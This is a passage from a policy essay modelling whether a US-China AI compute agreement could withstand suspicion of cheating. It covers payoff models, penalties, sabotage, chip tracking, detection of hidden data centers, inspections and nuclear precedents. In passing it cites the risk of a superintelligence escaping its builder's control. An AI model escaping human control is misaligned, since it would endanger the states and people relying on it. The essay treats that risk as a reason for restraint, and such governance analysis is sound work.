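| 100 | −100 | 125 | 83 percent | 9 percent |

In the first row, Aren tolerates more than twice as much suspicion if it expects the penalty to still apply when Boria is cheating. If the penalty does not apply in that case, L would have to be four times as large to bring the limit back to 75 percent.

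In the second row, complying alone would be a catastrophe, and the same penalty has little effect whether or not it survives. A penalty ten times heavier helps a lot, even when r is 0, because Aren might be wrong about Boria. If Boria is honest, Aren will suffer the full penalty, so a heavier penalty makes Aren want to be surer that Boria is cheating before it cheats too.

### Who would do the punishing

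In several models of an AI agreement, the punishment for cheating is that the other side stops complying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower, in which a country that discovers a secret advance restarts its own development. In one example, a 32 percent chance of discovering the advance in time is enough to deter it, provided the other country is complying. But the threat of a restart can't deter a government that believes its rival has already restarted. In Gan's model, racing by both countries remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also assume that an agreement collapses once anyone detects a violation. Under that assumption, a government that already expects the agreement to collapse loses little by violating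 it.

Other penalties could last longer. Scher and colleagues propose sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the forbidden development. The United States and China would lead the coalition that imposes them. For a smaller country, r might be close to 1, because Washington and Beijing would still want to punish it even if its neighbor had cheated too. For the United States and China, r would probably be much lower. If China thought the United States had a covert project, it might doubt that Washington could persuade other countries to punish China for the same offense. The United States could reason the same way if it suspected China.

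The parties might raise r by having third countries commit in advance to penalties against any cheater, such as cutting off chips or the machines that make them. This would work less well against China, which already faces American chip controls and is building its own supply, so it would lose less from a cutoff than it once would have. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what response would follow detection and what would make it a deterrent. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to the other country's market. A government could suspend market access even if it had also cheated, though its rival might then dismiss the penalty as ordinary trade conflict.

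The penalty also has to come soon enough. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the finished model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both countries keep acquiring chips during the pause, so two years later the follower would need less than six months. A government that suspects its rival would see that it had more to lose by waiting as the pause continued, and that the danger of a very low S was growing too. It might accept a serious risk of sanctions next year to avoid falling behind this year.

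### Greed without suspicion

A penalty can also fail when Aren trusts Boria completely. Suppose T, Aren's payoff from cheating on an honest Boria, is 100 because a successful covert project would give Aren a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. With an expected penalty of 10, cheating brings 90 and complying brings only 10. If inspectors catch 80 percent of cheaters, the penalty must exceed 112.5 to deter Aren.

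Greed and fear may both drive cheating in AI, because one state's decisive advantage would be the other's defeat. The last row of the table combines a T of 100 with an S of −100. A penalty of 125 is enough to deter Aren if it trusts Boria. But if the penalty would no longer apply once Boria cheated, it stops deterring Aren when Aren puts the chance that Boria is cheating at just over 9 percent.

### Is AI a prisoner's dilemma?

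Much of the argument over whether states could agree to stop short of superintelligence concerns the size of T, the payoff from cheating while the rival complies. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions used to justify racing: the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and put their survival first. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. An AI able to defeat the armies of great powers would be just as dangerous to its builder if it escaped control. And whoever controlled it could overthrow the government at home. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would build a superintelligence only if it thought another was doing so, and that the problem is therefore one of trust, with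 little need for enforcement.

Their illustrative payoffs, on the reading that fits their argument, are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. By the formula for the trust threshold, a state with these payoffs would hold back even if it thought there was up to an 89 percent chance that its rival was racing. In another of their examples, the threshold is only 10 percent. An American government thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds one because the 20 percent risk is greater than the 10 percent risk.

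Katzke and Futerman also reason that verification could be far from perfect because a race would be so much worse than mutual restraint. But the difference between those two outcomes, R − P, does not appear in the formula for the trust threshold, which uses R − T and P − S. A government that dreads a race may still tolerate very little suspicion if it has an even greater fear of being the only one to hold back.

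Those who expect a race often describe AI as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes two of them before arguing the opposite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control would be very unstable because a few months' lead could become permanent. He blamed both the incentive to race ahead and the suspicion that others would act on it. Hunter Ash objects to comparisons with nuclear deterrence because a country under nuclear attack can fire back, but a country that had kept its promise not to build a superintelligence would have no equivalent weapon to retaliate with.

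Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for when each side is right. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds. The first country to develop it receives A and the second receives B. If one country accelerates and the other is cautious, the cautious one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

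(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains on average by racing against a cautious rival. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent, the gain is 24. When c is 20, both countries race. When c is 30, they are in a fragile assurance game. The trust threshold in this model is 1 minus the gain divided by c, which is 20 percent here. Raising it to 50 percent requires a c of 48. A small suspicion is therefore still enough to start a race when c is just high enough that the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

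The LessWrong post has a similar model that uses the probability of disaster. If disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the game becomes an assurance game once a race has more than a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster. If disaster would be 99 times as bad, the crossing point falls to 1 percent. The post correctly notes that the harm from losing to the rival doesn't affect the crossing point, but it does affect how much suspicion the agreement can survive. With the nine-to-one ratio and a 15 percent chance of disaster, the trust threshold is 37 percent if losing is only as bad as winning is good, and about 11 percent if losing is as bad as disaster.

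The danger of racing can be so great that suspicion stops mattering. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If two states are equally capable and fairly sure what a superintelligence would require, and the loser gets nothing, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause becomes stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each state would pause even if it knew the other was racing. If one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the other, with little hope of winning safely, prefers to cut corners. Better evidence of the leader's honesty would not help in that case.

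### Do governments see the prize and the danger this way?

Whether a superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. It also cites writers who think espionage would soon erase any lead. If they are right, a state would gain less by cheating and lose less by complying alone. But a government acts on its own estimate of the advantage. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

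A leading state might calm that fear without giving up its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could persuade adversaries that it would not use an AI advantage to dominate them, and suggests that even slightly more confidence on their part might prevent a war. Under a compute agreement, the same reassurance would raise S, so the other party could tolerate more doubt about whether the leader was complying. But the reassurance would be hard to make convincing, as any promise of peace is.

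The danger of losing control is also uncertain, and governments may not weigh it as Katzke and Futerman expect. Katzke and Futerman argue that only a very rapid leap in capability could give one state a decisive advantage, and that such a leap would also be the hardest to control. A leader could still expect to gain that advantage while dismissing the danger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as signs that fear of uncontrolled AI is growing. Donald Trump's resistance to regulation in 2026 is evidence that this fear does not yet dominate American policy.

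Without an agreement, a government that sees a large prize and a small danger is probably in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that takes the danger seriously is probably in an assurance game. Effective penalties make this difference matter less. In the first example above, Aren began in a prisoner's dilemma, and the penalty moved it into an assurance game, where its choice depended on its suspicion of its rival. In every game that Abraham and colleagues analyze, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. They add that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating, and that the threat of future punishment weakens as AGI approaches, because AGI's arrival ends the game.

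### Punishing an honest rival by mistake

Aren could punish Boria by sabotaging its data centers even if Aren had a covert project of its own, so r could stay close to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that great powers can already deter each other with the threat of sabotage. A worried state could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs, then turn to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a treaty without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

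Sabotage depends on the same fear. By their account, a state can expect to lose its AI project if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", and that belief may be false. Suppose Aren would lose 5 points by attacking an honest data center in Boria and 95 by failing to stop a real covert project. Aren would attack once it thought the chance of cheating was above 5 percent. If that estimate were accurate, about 19 in 20 attacks made at that level of suspicion would hit an honest state.

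Mistaken attacks also make the penalty a weaker deterrent. If a state that complies still suffers the penalty with probability f, complying reduces its expected penalty by only (h − f)L. In the first row of the table, with r at 1, an f of 10 percent lowers Aren's highest tolerable suspicion from 75 to 59 percent. If f is 50 percent, Aren cheats even when it fully trusts Boria, because complying gives it too little protection from the penalty.

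Covert sabotage would create further suspicion. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. For the same reason, an honest developer whose run failed by accident might blame a rival, and its government might retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what each step of escalation means so that nobody misreads an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) doubts that everyone would understand the message, and notes that the threat slows development only if the people in charge believe that continuing would bring sabotage or war.

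The threat of sabotage might work without any attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that countries could police themselves and avoid work that looked provocative. Governments have also held back from attacking programs they feared. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but never did. But American leaders knew that program was real, whereas a government might be unsure whether a covert AI project exists. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose using the threat to demand inspections, so that a government deciding whether to attack would not have to rely on its spies alone.

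## Whether verification can lower suspicion in an AI compute agreement

Penalties do little to restrain a government that thinks its rival has already cheated, so a compute agreement would also need evidence that the rival is complying. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to keep control of the chips they know about, because inspectors could cut a building's power in the worst case. They also think the parties could track new chips from the factory onward, or halt production if tracking failed. They expect the search for already hidden chips to fail first, and a suspicious government would care most about that search.

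### Counting the chips

Epoch AI's public count traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million or so, about 1.1 million are attributed only to China as a whole, and the other 3.4 million belong to a mix of small known companies and unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They use that figure, which is a judgment rather than a count, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

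Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch, which looked only for large data centers, has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips. These numbers would do little to reassure an American official worried about China, especially since smugglers have taken an unknown number of chips there.

AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI, expects governments to do much better. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most of the chips sit in data centers too large to hide, and investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

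Public researchers have so far traced 78 percent to an owner. The other 20 percentage points would have to come from records that companies and governments now keep private. A government that expects its rival to falsify records would discount them, though it might trust sales records from before anyone expected a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of these records, which would expose less commercial information than handing over all of them.

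### Looking for data centers from outside

Unlike records, satellite images don't require the rival's cooperation, because a government can take its own. Their usefulness depends on the size of the data center. The table combines estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten with the schedule in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which would bring the largest clusters under monitoring first.

| H100-equivalents | Electricity use | Appearance from outside | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed | Monitoring begins by |
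|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-meter container | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | about 0.03 megawatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

One researcher wrote a program to find data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10,000-chip limit rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But they do not rule out that a state deliberately hiding its chips could have a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

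The deadlines in the draft roughly match the time that a cluster of each size would need to complete a forbidden training run. The match is worse for clusters whose size falls between the steps. For example, a cluster of 9,000 chips could reach the limit in 1.3 days at full speed, but it would not have to be monitored until day 10.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller clusters. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that 16 H100 chips and their cooling systems draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. A cluster with its own meter would stand out, because most businesses use far less power at night. Utilities already find loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms with similar power needs were stealing electricity at up to about 4,000 sites. The provincial utility compared the power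 entering each part of its network with the power its meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Some buildings use so much electricity that a meter could not rule out a small cluster inside. Parshall estimates that the United States has about 235,000 of them, and calculates how many random visits inspectors would need to find a secret training run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 16-chip clusters would need about 131 sites to finish within two years. Each visit would have a 131 in 235,000 chance of finding one, so a 95 percent chance of finding at least one would take about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year. The American workplace safety agency makes 30,000 inspections a year. Larger runs are easier to find because they need more sites. Finding a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take fewer than 300 visits a year, but finding one of 10²⁵ would take about 24,000, and runs closer to the draft agreement's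 limit of 10²⁴ would be even harder to find.

These figures assume that the inspectors can trust the electricity data. An American agency searching for a private company's chips in Ohio could trust it, but a Chinese agency worried about the American government would be relying on American utilities and inspectors whose honesty it doubts.

### Inspectors, chip records and witnesses

Inspectors can easily recognize a large data center once they are inside. The hard part is deciding where to send them and getting them in. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow up to 20 challenge inspections, or short-notice visits to suspected sites, in each country per year. The country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to hold one. Forty random visits over two years would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding one of Parshall's 131 sites, so challenge inspections would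 need good leads from intelligence agencies or witnesses.

The draft also requires the agreement's executive council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so each could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Blocking one would be only weak evidence of cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, yet no member has ever requested one.

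Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to get records of what a declared data center was doing. Security features inside a chip could log its work, devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing. They add three methods that depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They think each of the six could eventually verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

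That independence would matter to a government that expects concealment. Chinese officials have questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain back doors, so they might trust sensors that Chinese engineers had helped design and install, but not a log from an American chip. However, Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers solve many open problems. Even perfect chip records would not cover chips outside the declared data centers.

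Whistleblowers are available now and can report things that no satellite would see. The draft would offer them and their families asylum. How much their silence should reassure a rival depends on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to talk. If 500 people work on a covert project and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is 92 percent. With 20 people, it is under 10 percent. But people in a secret program don't decide independently, since they share fears, rewards and beliefs. Even in the huge Soviet biological weapons program, no senior scientist defected to the West until 1989.

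### Why a limit on hidden computing may be enough

No search could prove that a country has no hidden chips, but a government may not need proof. It may be enough to know that any project it has missed is too small to do much harm. Good accounting can lower Aren's suspicion of Boria, q. It can also raise S, Aren's payoff when it complies and Boria cheats. With the original payoffs (R at 10, T at 6 and P at 2), this second effect is large:

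| Largest project Boria could be hiding | S | Highest suspicion at which Aren complies |
|---|---|---|
| Large enough to defeat Aren | −100 | 3.8 percent |
| Large enough to gain an advantage | −10 | 25 percent |
| Too small to catch up with declared projects | 0 | 67 percent |

A cabinet with a suspicion of 10 percent would cheat if it thought a hidden project in Boria could defeat Aren. If it learned that Boria could hide only a small project, it would comply, even though its suspicion was still 10 percent.

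Plan A relies on this reasoning. Its scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. About half of the world's computing goes to AI research, so declared research has about 200 times as much computing as the covert project, which therefore progresses slowly.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates how much AI computing China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if China began a year before the deal and the United States carried out the plan competently. The 80 percent range is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing, or 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents if the world had 200 million. A median estimate was 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that investigators would find the project later. The group thinks investigators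 would very probably find a project as large as the one in the scenario, but it is less sure they would without new technology. By 2040 in the scenario, better lie detectors and new ways of checking AI work have made both governments confident that there is no covert project.

These are a few people's estimates about an agreement that doesn't exist, and members of the group disagreed about them while writing the plan. Much also depends on small errors. If investigators found 98.5 percent of 200 million chips, they would still miss 3 million, six times as many as the scenario's covert project has. Those chips would be much less dangerous scattered among many owners than gathered in one place.

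A given number of hidden chips would also be more alarming under some agreements than others. Under Plan A, declared projects continue to gain computing power, so a covert one is likely to stay behind. Scher and colleagues propose stopping large training runs altogether, which could let a covert project overtake everyone who complied. At full speed, 500,000 H100s would pass their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour. The stricter agreement therefore needs much better detection to give the same reassurance. However, each side would have more to fear from the collapse of Plan A, because governments could quickly turn its huge stock of declared chips to the research it had forbidden.

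### What a count of chips would miss

A limit on hidden computing goes out of date as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 hidden chips could do after two years what would have taken 9,000 at the start. Parshall uses an earlier assumption that efficiency would improve by only 50 percent a year under a strict agreement, in which case the same chips would do the work of 2,250 after two years. By slowing these gains, limits on research could keep a count of chips meaningful for longer.

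Averages also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven in one step. Daley notes that models can also gain abilities without a new training run, by using more computing to reason about each question.

Research is much harder to watch than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. That is below the 16 that the draft agreement would let anyone keep unmonitored. Developers still need more chips to test whether an idea works at a larger scale, and many ideas fail that test.

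Scher, who also helped to write the draft agreement, catalogs 28 measures that could help to verify limits on research:

| Purpose | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants |
| Watching declared research organizations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, tests for unexplained gains in ability |
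| Checking how declared chips are used | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods |
| Keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Security for AI models that can do AI research |

Not all of these are verification in the usual sense, and several need years of development. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding covert projects, and automated checks the best way to watch declared organizations. Reviewing training runs can also help expose hidden research, because someone who invents a better method in a small secret laboratory will probably want to use it on a large cluster. If inspectors monitor all the large clusters, they can notice that the method is new.

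Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can now contribute to frontier AI research, so investigators could reasonably hope to keep track of them. But AI systems are taking over more of this work. Once they can do nearly all of it, a covert project would need only chips, a copy of a capable model, and a few people, which leaves fewer who might reveal it. Scher therefore calls secret data centers the hardest problem for research limits too.

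In the discussion after AI Futures Project announced Plan A, one commenter asked what would happen if someone discovered an extremely efficient way to build a superintelligence and both governments knew it. Each could then run such a system in secret, and neither could rely on a count of the other's chips to rule this out. The commenter thought the deal could survive only if each government feared losing control enough to refuse to run the system even while suspecting that its rival might. In the assurance game, this means that P, the payoff when both sides cheat, would have to fall below S, the payoff for complying while the rival cheats.

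### How inspection creates fear of spying

Governments could reduce many of these doubts by letting inspectors see more, but that would expose them to other dangers. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. If the suspicious state needs to see more to trust the agreement than the inspected state feels safe showing, there is no treaty, even when both governments would prefer to comply.

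The distance between the two limits depends partly on the technology. Daley summarizes Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's comparison of missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in place and has few civilian uses, so satellites can count silos without revealing much else. A fermentation vat may produce beer, vaccines or weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. A data center shares features with both. A large one is easy to see, but the same chips may serve a chatbot, a military planner and an intelligence agency. An inspector who checks how the chips are connected and used could also learn how a leading laboratory trains its models and how quickly the country could increase its computing power in a crisis.

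Daley argues that fear of spying, doubt about compliance and domestic politics make each other worse. Suppose Aren wants to inspect 30 data centers in Boria, and Boria will accept 25. Boria then realizes that Aren's AI systems can infer military secrets from the inspectors' routine measurements, perhaps years after they were taken, and cuts its offer to 15. Fewer inspections leave Aren with more doubt. Opponents of the treaty in Aren's parliament use this doubt to demand 40, as American opponents of a test ban used the limits of seismology. Boria takes the new demand as proof that Aren wants to spy, and the two countries are now 25 data centers apart instead of five, although neither has cheated.

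AI systems that help inspectors detect a forbidden training run also help them discover other things a government wants to keep secret, so Daley concludes that stronger monitoring can make an agreement less likely. He describes a series of plausible reactions but does not measure how strong they are. A government that badly wanted the agreement might accept some spying or some doubt, in which case stronger monitoring need not make an agreement less likely.

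### Revealing less, testing together and starting small

One remedy is for inspectors to collect only what they need to judge compliance. Daley calls this "filterability" and wants the inspected country to be able to check for itself what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A trusted computer could examine the records of a training run and report only whether the run stayed below the limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization behind the draft agreement, describes such a system in a working paper, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. The system would trace each piece of AI work to the hardware that did it and repeat calculations on several different trusted computers, with no connection to outside networks. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says this is far from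 showing that a whole system could resist a hostile state.

The draft agreement shows how hard it is to let each government check its rival while protecting its own information. Challenge inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, but the technical body that runs the verification must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on judging the evidence for themselves, and a suspicious government probably would. But that government would also have to let its rival see the same kind of information about its own data centers.

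Joint testing could limit disputes about what the instruments can do. Daley proposes that engineers from both countries agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test for, try to defeat the proposed verification methods, and publish the range of uncertainty while keeping sensitive details secret. Opponents of the treaty could still say the remaining risk was too high, but it would be harder for them to invent a new technical objection whenever an agreement was close. An international group of scientists did similar work for the nuclear test ban, spending two decades developing and trying out ideas that became part of its monitoring network. Governments negotiating an AI agreement cannot wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with unofficial ones.

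Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the agreement they propose. The United States and China would start with public declarations and limited information about their chips. Later, they would exchange confidential yearly reports on the location and size of their data centers, and notify each other before very large training runs. They would then test methods for checking chip use and negotiate binding limits. Each country could see how its rival handled a small disclosure before risking a larger one. Honesty in the early stages would be only modest evidence of honesty later, because a state that planned to cheat on important limits would still have good reason to be honest about minor matters.

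### What nuclear inspectors have missed

Nuclear inspectors have done much better at checking declared material than at finding undeclared sites. After the IAEA missed Iraq's secret work on a bomb in the 1980s, its members agreed in 1997 on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

Inspectors and intelligence services together found evidence of cheating in North Korea and Iran, though in North Korea the evidence did not stop the program. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements in North Korea did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had made. Member states supplied intelligence about undeclared sites, and the agency demanded a special inspection, which North Korea refused. North Korea later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues also credit intelligence from member states, including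 satellite pictures and documents, with helping the agency investigate Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment.

South Africa is a more encouraging case. In 1993 its government revealed that it had secretly built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart. It opened old sites and records to the IAEA, which found no sign that the government's account of its nuclear material was incomplete. The inspectors had missed the bombs while they existed, but could give reassurance once the government wanted to prove that the bombs were gone.

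New supplies would be easier to track under a compute agreement than under a nuclear one, because far fewer factories can make advanced chips than can handle uranium. Other parts of verification would be harder. Nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can find on a wall years later, but a room that once held computer chips may show nothing. Millions of AI chips are already in civilian use. A secret nuclear program usually takes years, which gives intelligence services time to notice it, while a large AI training run can finish in months.

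### Building verification before the suspicion

A new agreement would start with little verification and a great deal of suspicion, and verification would have to work before suspicion destroyed the agreement. On day 10 of Scher and colleagues' schedule, inspectors would still be looking for clusters smaller than 1,000 chips. Even after a year of clean reports, each government might doubt that the inspectors would have found cheating if there had been any. The draft's commentary warns that, without mutual confidence that neither power is hiding chips, the agreement could collapse "due to suspicion of covert development". Leaders might have to weigh the risk that a rival's covert project would succeed against the risk of ending the agreement and racing openly.

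Governments could begin some of the verification work without a treaty by tracking new chips, preserving old sales records and testing sensors in their own data centers. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state AI facilities probably did not exist yet. If that is still true, records collected now would be a useful baseline because they would cover a period when there was little to hide. With each year of delay, there are more chips to trace and a small hidden cluster can do more.

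Building the verification system early would not make a rival trust it. Chinese and American officials would each have little reason to trust sensors that only the other country had tested. Engineers from both countries would need to help develop and test the system before their governments had agreed on any limits, which requires some cooperation between governments that do not yet trust each other.

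The parties could also phase in the limits more slowly than the inspections. For the first year or two, they might declare their chips and admit inspectors but continue most of their AI development. A government that wrongly trusted its rival would lose much less during this period, so the agreement could survive more suspicion while the inspectors built up a record. But dangerous development would also continue. The more urgent the danger seems, the harder it will be to justify the wait, and the more a government will have to rely on inspections it does not yet trust.
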